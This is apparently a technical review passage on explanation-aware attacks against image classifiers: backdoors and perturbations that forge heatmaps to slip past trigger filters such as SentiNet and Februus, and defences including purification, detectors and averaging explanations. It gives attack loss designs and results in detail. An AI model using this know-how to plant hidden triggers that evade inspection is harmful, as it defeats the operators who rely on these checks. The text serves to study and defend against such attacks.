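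The operator chooses the threshold that removes as much as possible while lowering accuracy on clean test pictures by less than two percentage points. For CIFAR-10, this threshold was 0.7. Februus reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 0.25%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90.8% to 90.2%. On two sets of traffic signs and one of faces, the success rate fell to 0.12% or less. The filter took 6 to 30 milliseconds per picture, compared with about 2.5 seconds for SentiNet by its designers' estimate.

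### Early attempts to hide the trigger

Both teams considered attackers who know that the filter uses GradCAM. Chou and colleagues found that faint noise across the whole image could change the heatmap almost arbitrarily, but they excluded such noise because their attacker controls only a small region. They then designed patches to fool the model without showing up in the heatmap. At best, about 10% of attempts achieved both. These tests changed only the patch, although SentiNet is also meant to stop attackers who train the network.

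Doan and colleagues tested an attacker who trained a backdoored traffic-sign network with an extra penalty on the size of the GradCAM heatmap for triggered pictures. A strong penalty reduced both accuracy and attack success. The model's average confidence also fell below 20%, which could alert an operator.

The choice of penalty may explain part of this result. Their network, like ResNet20, computes the class score by adding a constant to the sum of the heatmap's values, taken before GradCAM sets the negative ones to zero. If none of these values is positive, the score cannot exceed the constant, so emptying the heatmap makes a confident prediction harder. Moving the highlight elsewhere avoids this conflict, but Doan and colleagues report similar trends when they tried to move it or make it random, so the empty heatmap was not the only problem.

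Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, moved the heatmap away from the trigger. They hid a backdoor in the code that computes the training loss. Their loss penalised the model wherever the heatmap for the attacker's class was stronger with the trigger than without it. On ImageNet photographs, the trigger worked 99.97% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 0.3% lower. They concluded from the heatmaps that SentiNet would fail, but did not report detection rates for the full filter.

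### Both filters against an explanation backdoor

Noppel and colleagues tested the filters on CIFAR-10 against explanation-preserving backdoors, with "automobile" as the attacker's target class. They trained two versions of the backdoor, one using squared error to compare heatmaps and the other using structural difference. They used an ordinary backdoor as the baseline.

For SentiNet, they measured how much the cut-out region overlapped the trigger on all 10,000 test pictures. They then calculated SentiNet's two numbers for 400 cases, using 2,000 clean pictures for the pasting test. To see whether these numbers could separate triggered from clean inputs, they trained a classifier on 320 of the cases and tested it on the other 80. For Februus, they used 2,500 test pictures and the threshold that worked best, 0.67. The table gives the figures from Noppel's thesis, with SentiNet at its usual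 threshold of 15%.

| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Explanation backdoor, squared error | Explanation backdoor, structural difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet: overlap of cut-out and trigger (0 to 1) | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| SentiNet: distance between triggered and clean inputs | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| SentiNet: cases classified correctly | 99% | 61% | 65% |
| Attack success before Februus | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
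| Attack success after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Accuracy before Februus | 92.5% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy after Februus | 85.6% | 84.0% | 84.7% |

The second row gives the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. Its maximum with natural logarithms is $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or about 0.83, so SentiNet's numbers for the ordinary backdoor probably did not overlap with those for clean inputs.

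On the explanation backdoors, the classifier did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was between 56% and 65% at all five thresholds tested, which ranged from 15% to 55%. With 80 test cases, most of these results are hard to distinguish from chance, although all ten were above 50%. The classifier had an advantage over SentiNet because it learned from labelled examples of the attack, whereas SentiNet sees only clean inputs.

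Februus had no effect on the explanation backdoors but reduced accuracy by about seven points, because it removed useful parts of the picture and left the trigger in place. Doan and colleagues allow a loss of only two points, so an operator who followed their rule would have to remove less of each picture. The 6.3% for the ordinary backdoor therefore comes from a setting that favours Februus.

### Why better settings would not help

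Chou and colleagues assumed that a region able to change the label of many pictures must also stand out in the heatmap. This assumption fails for an explanation backdoor, because the trigger still changes almost every label but the attacker has trained the model so that the heatmap highlights something else.

GradCAM makes the trigger easy to hide because the class score depends only on the sum of the heatmap. Training can therefore move the trigger's contribution from the corner to the dog's head without changing the label or the confidence. In the small ResNet used in these tests, the last activation maps have only 8 by 8 positions, and each position can receive signals from most of the picture. This would also explain why hiding the trigger reduced accuracy so little.

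SentiNet's later steps cannot correct the error, because they test only the region that GradCAM selects. Pasting a dog's head onto 2,000 pictures does not test a patch in the corner. Changing the threshold does not help either, since the overlap with the trigger never exceeded 0.01. More clean pictures or a better generative network would not fix the problem.

Dual backdoors should evade both filters for the same reason, if the forged highlight lies away from the trigger. Prediction-preserving backdoors leave the label correct, so SentiNet has no suspicious label to trace to a region, and Februus might repaint the falsely highlighted area while leaving the trigger in place. Both expectations are based on how the filters work, because Noppel and colleagues tested the filters only against explanation-preserving backdoors.

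### Composite attacks

An explanation backdoor requires control over the training loss. Composite attacks, which Noppel and Wressnegger introduced in 2025, need less control during training and more work afterwards. The attacker first plants an ordinary backdoor by adding triggered pictures with the wrong label to the training data. In the experiments described in Noppel's thesis, these amounted to 1% of the data. Once the model is in use, the attacker places the trigger in a picture and adds a faint perturbation to all the other pixels, which forges the heatmap:

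$$\tilde{x} = (x \oplus \tau) + \delta, \qquad \delta_i = 0 \text{ wherever the trigger covers pixel } i$$

Here $x \oplus \tau$ is the picture with the trigger $\tau$ pasted in, and $\delta$ is a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range. The attacker finds $\delta$ in 500 steps that keep the target label and bring the heatmap closer to the desired one. Unlike with an explanation backdoor, the attacker can choose a different forged heatmap for every picture at the time of the attack. The attack also uses the kind of noise that Chou and colleagues had excluded.

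In one experiment, the attack was meant to move the highlight to the corner opposite the trigger. The table shows how much of the trigger GradCAM still marked as relevant at different thresholds on a heatmap scaled from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Ordinary backdoor | Explanation backdoor | Composite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 39% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| 50% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 70% | 60% | 0% | 3% |
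| 90% | 13% | 0% | 1% |

The composite attack hid the trigger less completely than the explanation backdoor, probably because the attacker must leave the trigger's pixels unchanged. In a separate test on clean models, Noppel left one quarter of each picture unperturbed and found that the forged heatmap was least accurate there. When an explanation backdoor is trained, by contrast, the forgery appears first in the quarter that contains the trigger.

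Based on these figures, the two filters would probably perform differently. At a threshold near 70%, Februus would remove about 3% of the trigger, which is unlikely to disable it. At SentiNet's 15% threshold, GradCAM would still mark between 15% and 39% of the trigger. These are averages, so SentiNet might obtain a small piece of the trigger from every picture, or all of it from a few, in which case it could still catch some attacks. Noppel measured the overlap but did not run either filter on composite attacks.

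The high coverage for the ordinary backdoor also makes GradCAM look more precise than it is. At the 10% threshold, the trigger made up only 4% of the highlighted area, so a filter that removes this area also removes a lot of the harmless image. Simple Gradients would have been a poor replacement, because at the same threshold it marked only 25% of the trigger in the ordinary backdoor, where nobody had attacked the explanation.

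Doan and colleagues had also tried to mislead GradCAM with noise, but succeeded only with perturbations above 0.15, at which point the model ignored the trigger. The composite attack limits perturbations to about 0.03, a fifth as large if both use the same pixel scale, and its trigger still worked on nearly every picture. It optimises the label and the heatmap together and protects the trigger's pixels, which probably explains much of the difference.

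The attacker needs access to the trained model to disguise the heatmap. When Noppel tested images perturbed for one model on two others with the same backdoor, the trigger still changed the label almost every time, but the perturbation no longer hid it in the heatmap. For the opposite-corner target, the heatmap's error rose from 0.025 to 0.145, almost the same as the 0.148 for a trigger with no perturbation. An attacker without the weights therefore still has a working backdoor, but GradCAM can expose it. The same may happen if the operator removes faint noise from the input before SentiNet examines it, though nobody has tested that combination.

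### Cleaning training data by grouping heatmaps

A developer can also use heatmaps to look for poisoned pictures before they reach the final model. Class Artifact Compensation groups training pictures by their heatmaps and combines the heatmaps in each group, so a person can see what the group has in common. If the heatmaps for hundreds of pictures labelled "automobile" all highlight the same corner, the developer has reason to inspect that corner.

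If the developer downloads that model from the attacker, an explanation-preserving backdoor could give each poisoned picture the heatmap of its clean version. The poisoned pictures would then be scattered among the normal groups. A backdoor that always highlights the same square would be easier to spot, because the identical heatmaps would form a separate group.

The attacker's task is much harder if the developer trains the model on the poisoned data, because the attacker would have to add the heatmap-forging perturbations to the pictures before the model exists. In the composite experiments, perturbations made for one model did not work on others. Training on the perturbed pictures might change this, but the explanation backdoors that one student planted through data alone were fragile. The expected weakness is therefore more serious for borrowed models than for models the developer trains.

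### Would a more robust heatmap make the filters usable again?

Adversarial training might help trigger filters against composite attacks, in which the attacker adds a faint perturbation to move GradCAM's highlight away from the trigger. Without the perturbation, GradCAM highlights the trigger, so the disguise fails if faint noise cannot move the highlight. Hahnemann and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training kept GradCAM heatmaps nearly unchanged under perturbations of the same size as those in the composite attack. A developer who trains the model this way could reasonably expect SentiNet and Februus to recover much of their effect, although the experiments did not include backdoors.

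However, the heatmap must not become too stable, because SentiNet and Februus work only if adding the trigger changes it. A method that keeps the heatmap the same whenever only a few pixels change, no matter how much, would hide a small patch from these filters. They need heatmaps that stay stable under faint changes across the whole picture but change when a small area is altered strongly. The usual limit on how much each pixel may change separates the two cases, because a visible patch exceeds it.

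Stability gives no such protection against explanation backdoors, because the attacker trains the model and can make the false heatmap as stable as the true one. Noppel showed this for SmoothGrad. When the attacker included SmoothGrad in the training loss, the model with the explanation-preserving backdoor gave every triggered picture the target label, and its heatmaps were as close to the originals for triggered pictures as for clean ones.

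DiffGradCAM is more promising because it resisted models trained to produce misleading heatmaps. But if it also uses the late activation maps, an attacker who knows about it could try to move the contrast between classes to another position in those maps. Replacing the normalisation layers, as Kadir and colleagues propose, might restore the heatmap too. In their GradCAM test, however, this repair also disabled the trigger, which would make the filter largely unnecessary.

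A defender could also check the heatmap against the model's predictions. SentiNet already classifies each segment of the picture separately, but it discards the segments that receive the predicted label. In the example of the dog, these would include any segment where the trigger alone produces "automobile". SentiNet could also paste those segments onto clean pictures and compare their effect with that of the region GradCAM selected. If the highlighted head has no effect but a segment from the corner turns every picture into an "automobile", the heatmap is misleading.

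This check would not depend on GradCAM to locate the trigger, but it remains untested. The segmentation software might fail to isolate a patch of a few pixels. An attacker could also train the backdoor to respond only when the trigger appears in a complete picture, so that it would not work in an isolated segment. The trigger should still work when SentiNet pastes the right segment onto a clean picture. Pasting every segment onto clean pictures would counter this evasion but require many more predictions per input.

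## Cleaning or rejecting inputs without using explanations

SentiNet and Februus fail when the attacker controls the heatmap they rely on. Other input defences don't use heatmaps. Some clean every input before it reaches the model, and others reject inputs that make the model behave abnormally. Researchers developed nearly all of them against attacks that target only the prediction.

### Adding random noise

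The simplest way to clean an input is to add random noise to try to disrupt the attack. Noppel tried this on models with a dual explanation backdoor, in which a small patch changes both the label and the heatmap. Accuracy on clean images began to fall at a noise factor of 0.25 standard deviations, but the attack's success rate did not begin to fall until 2.5. The forged heatmaps also persisted until the noise was strong. Adding enough noise to disable the backdoor would therefore severely reduce the classifier's accuracy.

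A patch survives noise because the network's early layers combine neighbouring pixels, which partly cancels out random noise but not a solid square. The attacker has also trained the model to respond to the patch on any background.

Noise disrupts a fine perturbation more easily, because the attacker computes it from the gradients at one exact image. Adding noise changes those gradients, so the same pixel changes may no longer add up to the same effect. How much this helps depends on how much the gradients vary between nearby images. In a perfectly linear model, the gradients are the same everywhere, so the perturbation would keep its full average effect.

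Disrupting an attack does not necessarily restore the correct heatmap. In the one-pixel function from the first section, moving the input from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the slope from 1 to −4. If a defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the attacked input lands above 0.5, where the slope is −4, in 51% of cases and the clean input in 49%. The attack then makes almost no difference, but the clean input also gets the wrong slope about half the time.

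### Redrawing the image with a generative model

Stronger cleaning methods replace the image with a similar one produced by a generative model. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it, a process that tends to lose faint patterns. A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. The defender can search for the $z$ that minimises $\lVert G(z)-x\rVert^2$ and pass $G(z)$ to the classifier in place of the input $x$. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an early GAN defence of this kind, which outputs an image close to the input but without the perturbation.

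*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model instead. Suppose an attacker has changed every pixel value in a small photograph of a dog by 8/255 of its range. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use, this is about 0.06, so a pixel value of 0.20 might now be 0.26. The purifier first shrinks all values slightly and adds noise:

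$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\alpha$ sets its strength. With $\alpha=0.9$, the attacked pixel becomes 0.25 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. The clean pixel would have become 0.19 plus the same noise, so the attacker's change is now small compared with the noise.

Next, a network trained to remove noise from ordinary photographs estimates the noise and subtracts part of it, then repeats this on the result. Each pass makes the image more like the training photographs, which don't contain this kind of faint speckle. The pixel might end up at 0.18 or 0.22, depending on the random noise. The classifier then labels the redrawn image, and the operator computes the heatmap from it.

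The noise hides the perturbation in each pixel but not in the image as a whole. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 3.3, which is ten times the noise's standard deviation along the perturbation's direction. Purification therefore works only if the denoising network removes the pattern, and an attacker can search for patterns that the network keeps.

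*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the image's content. In the *ADBM* (2024) experiments, robustness kept rising and clean accuracy kept falling as noise was added over more steps, so no setting tested avoided this trade-off. DiffPure is also too slow for real-time use. It cannot remove colour-related corruptions, so it would probably not stop a trigger like the photo filter in Fang and Choromanska's backdoors.

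### Does the perturbation-size argument hold?

Noppel argues that cleaning should carry over because forging a heatmap takes at least as much perturbation as forging a label. This argument holds only in part. A purifier that stops every label flip up to some perturbation size also stops every attack within that size that changes the label, whatever heatmap the attacker wants. But real purifiers stop only some label flips, and explanation-aware attacks may be among those they miss.

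Controlling the heatmap may also add little difficulty for the attacker. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), attackers changed the label while making the heatmap highlight a random patch. Having to control the heatmap barely reduced how often they succeeded in changing the label.

The argument does not apply to prediction-preserving attacks, which do not have to cross a class boundary. In the one-pixel function, a step of 0.002 was enough to forge the slope. Hahnemann and colleagues needed many more attack steps to forge a heatmap than to flip a label, but the number of steps measures the attacker's work rather than the size of the perturbation.

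A different reason to expect cleaning to disrupt these attacks is that a targeted heatmap has to match the attacker's design at many positions at once, whereas flipping a label only requires one class score to overtake another. Small changes to the image should therefore disrupt the heatmap more easily than the flipped label. But the closest measurement so far, Fang and Choromanska's smoothing test, used a backdoor trigger, not a perturbation computed for one image.

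### Simple filters against attacks that preserve the heatmap

Two experiments tested cleaning against explanation-preserving perturbations, with very different results. In *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) built one fixed perturbation that made networks label about three-quarters of dog pictures "goose" while keeping the heatmaps nearly normal. They then cleaned 30 attacked pictures with pairs of filters chosen from three: reducing the number of brightness levels, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and randomly resizing and padding the picture. The networks still labelled only two to four of the pictures "goose", depending on the pair. The researchers did not measure whether the filters changed the heatmaps.

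The same filters, applied one at a time, did much worse in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023). This attack starts with five perturbed versions of a picture, made to flip the label and preserve the heatmap on a different network. It then queries the filtered system and recombines the versions until one flips the label. With any one of these filters in place, or with a fourth, JPEG compression, the attack succeeded on 81% to 100% of pictures. Most heatmaps closely resembled those of the clean pictures, though the results were less stable for CAM on one of the networks.

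Feedback from the filtered system explains only part of the difference. The median attack needed five queries, enough to try the five starting versions, so at least half of the attacks probably succeeded without adapting to this feedback. This attacker also had an easier goal, since any wrong label counted as success, and faced one filter instead of two.

### Attackers who prepare for the purifier

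Generative purifiers also protect less well against adaptive attackers, at least when the attacker's goal is to change the label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested eight purifiers, each in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier. They first tried an ordinary attack that ignored the purifier, then one that optimised the perturbation through a small stand-in diffusion model with only three denoising steps. The second attack had no access to the purifiers under test. No pixel changed by more than 4/255. The table shows some of the results.

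| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Success of ordinary attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 87.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 89.4% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff, a later diffusion purifier | 95.4% | 5.0% | 58.0% |

The adaptive attack took 2.3 minutes per image. Its success against simple filters shows that a perturbation made to survive strong cleaning often survives weak cleaning too. However, the attacker knew the classifier, which made the task easier.

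An explanation-aware attacker could use the same approach and optimise for a forged heatmap instead of a wrong label. This would require more computation, because forging a gradient-based heatmap involves second derivatives. Wang and colleagues did not test this attack, but their results still give reason to distrust any future test in which the attacker ignores the purifier. Noppel also warns that attackers with full access can target the generative model itself.

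### Does the correct heatmap come back?

A purifier can restore the label without restoring the explanation. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (2023) offers some evidence that purification can also restore the explanation. An ordinary attack on a ResNet-101 drew the GradCAM highlight away from the object, and after purification the heatmaps looked almost the same as those for the clean images. But the paper compared example heatmaps by eye, and the attack had disturbed them only as a side effect of changing the label.

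As of April 2026, Noppel knew of no cleaning method developed specifically for explanation-aware attacks. A partial exception is the work of Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, who combined noise and a diffusion denoiser to keep both predictions and attention heatmaps stable. Their proof starts from how well anyone could distinguish the clean image from the attacked one after adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a perturbation $\delta$, a standard measure of this difference, the Rényi divergence of order $a>1$, satisfies

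$$D_a\le\frac{a\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Later processing by the denoiser and the transformer cannot increase the divergence. If the divergence is small enough, the predicted class and most of the top-ranked image patches in the heatmap stay the same. This guarantee does not depend on the attacker's goal, so it also covers prediction-preserving attacks.

In practice, the guarantee covers only tiny perturbations. The default noise was 8/255, the same as the attack's limit for each colour value. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 196,608 colour values, and if the attacker changes each by the full 8/255, the bound is over 98,000. A useful guarantee needs a bound of a few units at most.

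The evidence for protection against larger perturbations therefore comes from the experiments. Hu and colleagues used a standard 10-step attack and describe no attack aimed at the heatmap. They erased the pixels each heatmap ranked highest and measured how much accuracy remained. A lower score means the heatmap was better at identifying the important pixels. The score was 15 with noise and denoising, 19 with denoising alone, 21 with noise alone and 38 with neither.

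Other figures in the paper give reason for caution. On ImageNet, the undefended transformer's classification accuracy ranges from 78% to 82% depending on the explanation method, even though computing a heatmap cannot change a prediction. The defence's reported gain, from 82% to 85%, is no larger than this unexplained variation.

Purification probably changes the explanations of clean images as well. Wang and colleagues found that purifiers rarely restore an image to its original state, and that diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to clean inputs. DiffPure alone caused the classifier to mislabel about 5% of photographs it had previously labelled correctly. For these photographs, the heatmap explains a different class, and it may also change for photographs that keep their label. Random noise can also produce a different heatmap each time the operator processes the same photograph.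 None of these studies measured how much the heatmaps of clean images change.

The operator also has to decide which image to explain. If $g$ is the purifier and $f$ the classifier, the gradient for the original image is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla f(g(x))$$

where $J_g$ records how the cleaned image changes with the original. A heatmap computed from the cleaned image alone leaves out this factor. If the purifier has redrawn a blurred shape as a dog's ear, the heatmap can highlight the ear without revealing that the purifier supplied it.

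### Rejecting suspicious inputs

A detector refuses an input instead of repairing it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) introduced one that reuses simple filters. As *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes, the defender compares the model's outputs before and after filtering and rejects the input if they differ too much:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(s(x))\rVert_1>T$$

Here $f$ gives the class probabilities, $s$ is the filter and $T$ is a threshold. If the model classifies an attacked dog picture as a "cat" before filtering and a "dog" afterwards, the difference is large. In a prediction-preserving attack, the model classifies the picture as a "dog" both times, so there are no grounds for rejecting it.

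A defender could compare the heatmaps before and after filtering instead. This may cause false alarms, because filtering can also change the heatmaps of clean images.

Other detectors look for unusual activity inside the network. The defender records the activations $z(x)$ of a hidden layer on clean images and computes the mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and the covariance $\Sigma$. A new input assigned to class $c$ then gets the score

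$$(z(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z(x)-\mu_c)$$

which is high for activations that are rare among clean images of that class. Suppose a neuron usually has a value of about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 4.5 is five standard deviations away, which suggests an attack even if the final label looks normal.

Noppel expects detectors of this kind to work about as well on explanation-aware attacks as on other attacks, provided they do not use explanations. For attacks that preserve the prediction, the result probably depends on the explanation method. It did when Fang and Choromanska tried Activation Clustering on their backdoors, although they tested triggers rather than fine perturbations. A detector that examines the late activation maps before the network averages them should find more evidence of an attack that forges GradCAM heatmaps than of one that forges Simple Gradients.

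Some detectors combine the network's outputs with attributions. *PASA* (2024) presents one and acknowledges that explanation-preserving attacks weaken such methods, though it found Integrated Gradients more resistant than plain gradients. The paper suggests adding features from several hidden layers to make the detector less dependent on attributions, but an adaptive attacker could keep those features normal too. Noppel lists as an open question how well current detectors and cleaning methods work on explanation-aware inputs, especially for prediction-preserving attacks.

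### Cleaning a composite attack

Against a composite attack, a purifier may remove the faint perturbation that forges the heatmap but leave the backdoor working. In Noppel's experiments, the trigger alone produced the attacker's label on 99.6% of pictures. The trigger was a white square with a black border, which has a contrast of 2 on the scale from −1 to 1. That is about six times the noise in a single pixel in the DiffPure example with $\alpha=0.9$, so a denoiser may well keep the square as part of the scene. The cleaned picture would then still get the wrong label, but GradCAM could highlight the trigger again.

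## Averaging, combining and projecting explanations

Cleaning alters the picture before it reaches the model, but an operator can also leave both unchanged and compute the heatmap differently. This cannot lower the model's accuracy, but it does not protect predictions either. If an attacker flips the label, a better heatmap can at most show that something is wrong.

### Averaging over noisy copies

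SmoothGrad makes $q$ copies of the input, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient for every copy and averages the results:

$$\bar h(x)=\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{\partial \max_c l_c(x+\varepsilon_j)}{\partial x},\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Software typically drops the signs after averaging. In the one-pixel function from the first section, noise of standard deviation 0.05 gives an average slope of −1.46 at 0.499 and −1.54 at 0.501, where the exact slopes are 1 and −4. The attacker's small step therefore barely changes the average slope, although neither average matches the exact slope at its input. With enough copies, the average approaches the exact gradient of a blurred version of the function, so SmoothGrad's sampling has roughly the same effect as using Softplus inside the network.

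Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input works against attackers who search for places where the gradient changes abruptly. A backdoor does not depend on such places. Its trigger patch survives the noise, so the noisy copies have much the same forged gradient, and averaging preserves it.

Noppel tested SmoothGrad on a dual backdoor built for Simple Gradients, averaging over 50 noisy copies of each input, with noise of 0.2 times the pixel range. This raised the mean squared error between the displayed heatmap and the attacker's target by only 0.112. By comparison, the error relative to a target square was about 2.3 for Simple Gradients heatmaps that a backdoor had not been trained to forge.

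An adaptive attacker removed even this small effect by including SmoothGrad in the training loss, as with the explanation-preserving backdoor. Every triggered picture received the attacker's label, and accuracy on clean pictures was 90%, compared with 92% for the original model. The distance to the target was 0.011, lower than for the backdoors that forged plain gradients. Smoothing may have made the attacker's task easier, because Simple Gradients tends to produce isolated bright pixels, which are hard to turn into a solid square.

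Other versions use uniform instead of Gaussian noise, or add the noise to the model's weights instead of its input. Noppel describes these versions but tested only noisy inputs against the backdoors.

### Combining several methods

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, average the heatmaps of different methods instead of different copies. They scale each heatmap so that its scores sum to one, then take the mean:

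$$\bar h(x)=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}h_j(x)$$

Their argument for averaging assumes that a true heatmap $h^*$ exists, even if nobody knows it. The squared error of the average then satisfies

$$\lVert\bar h-h^*\rVert^2=\frac1J\sum_j\lVert h_j-h^*\rVert^2-\frac1J\sum_j\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the typical error of a single method, and the second measures how much the methods disagree. Suppose a pixel's true score is 0.5 and two methods give it 0.3 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The mean score is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.01. The difference between 0.10 and 0.01 is 0.09, which is the disagreement term.

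The formula guarantees that the average beats the typical method, but not that it beats the best one. If an attack forges one of three heatmaps and leaves the others intact, the average moves only a third as far as the forged heatmap does. The formula also implies that averaging gives no benefit if the attack makes all three methods show the same false heatmap, because they no longer disagree.

The defence therefore depends on how hard it is to fool several methods at once. Rieger and Hansen tested this with perturbed photographs and a standard VGG-16 classifier. They averaged the heatmaps from Simple Gradients, LRP and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of Simple Gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The attacker knew the model, the methods and their weights in the average, and tried to make each photograph's heatmap resemble another photograph's. The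 table shows how much closer the attack brought the heatmap to its target, averaged over 100 photographs, so lower is better for the defender. The last column gives the mean squared change in the photograph.

| Explanation | Gain in correlation with target | Gain in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Change in photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Gradients | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
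| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

Averaging clearly hindered the attacker, but the attack still raised the correlation by 0.54, which is a substantial forgery. By mean squared error, the average was barely better than Simple Gradients alone. In a second test, the attacker tried to remove all relevance from a square in the middle of the image. The average kept 14% of the original relevance there, and the single methods kept 1% to 6%, so the attack largely succeeded against all of them.

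As the last column shows, the attacker used a smaller perturbation against the average than against any single method. Rieger and Hansen take this as further support for averaging, but it also makes the comparison less fair. The gap might have been narrower if every attack had used the same perturbation size.

Averaging did not make clean heatmaps worse. On 90 photographs in which ten people had marked the relevant regions, the average agreed with the markings about as well as SmoothGrad or GradCAM. A combination of just SmoothGrad and GradCAM agreed at least as well as either alone on all three networks. However, the attack experiments left out GradCAM because earlier work had not shown it to be vulnerable to these attacks, so they don't show how well an average that includes it would resist them.

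### How well attacks transfer between methods

Several researchers hope that combining explanations will help defend against attacks, because attacks made for one method often fail on another. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* measured this for explanation-preserving perturbations with four methods. These were Simple Gradients; CAM; MASK, which looks for the parts of a picture that destroy the prediction when replaced with noise; and RTS, a separate network that learns to draw heatmaps in one pass.

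An attack made for Simple Gradients moved that method's heatmap by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary attack on the label. It moved the heatmaps of the other three methods by 0.22 to 0.24, about as much as the ordinary attack did. An operator who looked at a second method would therefore have had a good chance of noticing the attack. But attacks made for CAM were also partly hidden in the RTS heatmap, which they moved by 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary attack.

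The researchers proposed using several complementary explanation methods together but did not test this. They noted that the methods' heatmaps can disagree even on clean pictures, which makes them hard to combine, and that an attacker could optimise against all the methods at once.

For explanation-preserving attacks, averaging is probably the wrong way to combine the methods. If three heatmaps look normal and the fourth highlights something strange, the average dilutes the only warning. Showing the heatmaps side by side, or raising an alarm when they disagree more than usual, would make better use of that warning.

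*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* also tried a second countermeasure, which retrains the explanation method and leaves the classifier alone. This is possible for RTS because it is itself a neural network. During training, the researchers attacked each picture $x$ to obtain $A(x)$, then added a term to the loss that rewards a difference between the two heatmaps:

$$-\lVert g(x)-g(A(x))\rVert_1$$

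Here $g$ is the RTS network. After this training, the attack no longer produced normal-looking heatmaps, and the heatmaps for clean pictures barely changed. The retrained network also reacted more strongly when random noise caused the classifier to make mistakes.

This is the opposite of training for stability and has the opposite drawback, which is that it could help an attacker who only wants to disturb the heatmap. The evidence comes from one explanation method, and most methods have no weights of their own to retrain.

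### A backdoor that fools three methods at once

An attacker who controls the model has more freedom than one who perturbs an image, because the weights can change by any amount as long as the model still works normally on clean inputs. Rieger and Hansen assume that the attacker cannot change the model, and note that earlier attacks on the weights had already generalised across methods.

Noppel measured how well a backdoor transfers between explanation methods. The backdoor preserves the model's prediction but makes the heatmap show a square. The table gives the mean squared error between the displayed heatmap and the square, so a low value means a successful forgery.

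| Method the operator uses | Backdoor trained on Simple Gradients | Backdoor trained on GradCAM | Backdoor trained on Relevance-CAM | Backdoor trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Gradients | 0.120 | 2.315 | 2.310 | 0.050 |
| GradCAM | 1.517 | 0.043 | 0.581 | 0.030 |
| Relevance-CAM | 1.613 | 0.350 | 0.057 | 0.030 |

The first three backdoors did not transfer between Simple Gradients and the other two methods. GradCAM and Relevance-CAM both build their heatmaps from late activation maps, and a backdoor for one partly worked on the other.

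For the last column, Noppel trained a "mixed" backdoor by replacing the heatmap term in the attacker's loss with a weighted sum over a set $M$ of methods:

$$\sum_{h\in M} w_h\,d\big(h(x),r_x^{h}\big),\qquad \sum_{h\in M} w_h=1$$

Here $r_x^h$ is the heatmap the attacker wants method $h$ to show. With equal weights, one backdoor forged the heatmaps of all three methods. Another table in the thesis gives a larger error of 0.16 for one method, but this is still far below the errors of more than 1.5 for failed transfers. The backdoored model classified 91% of clean pictures and 80% of triggered pictures correctly. With a backdoor for a single method, accuracy on triggered pictures was 82% to 89%. Dual and explanation-preserving versions of the mixed backdoor changed the label every time.

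These accuracies are approximate. The thesis gives them in whole percentages, and some mixed models appear to reach 95% or 96% on clean pictures although the original model reached only 92%, which suggests a small test sample. The heatmap result is clearer, and it means that averaging these three methods would not protect against the attack. The experiment does not directly test Rieger and Hansen's average, because Simple Gradients is the only method in both experiments.

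Noppel points out that an attacker cannot know which methods an operator will use and probably cannot optimise for all of them. This gives the operator some advantage, especially if they use an unusual method. But an attacker inserts a backdoor before the operator runs the model, and many operators will choose from the same few methods in popular software libraries.

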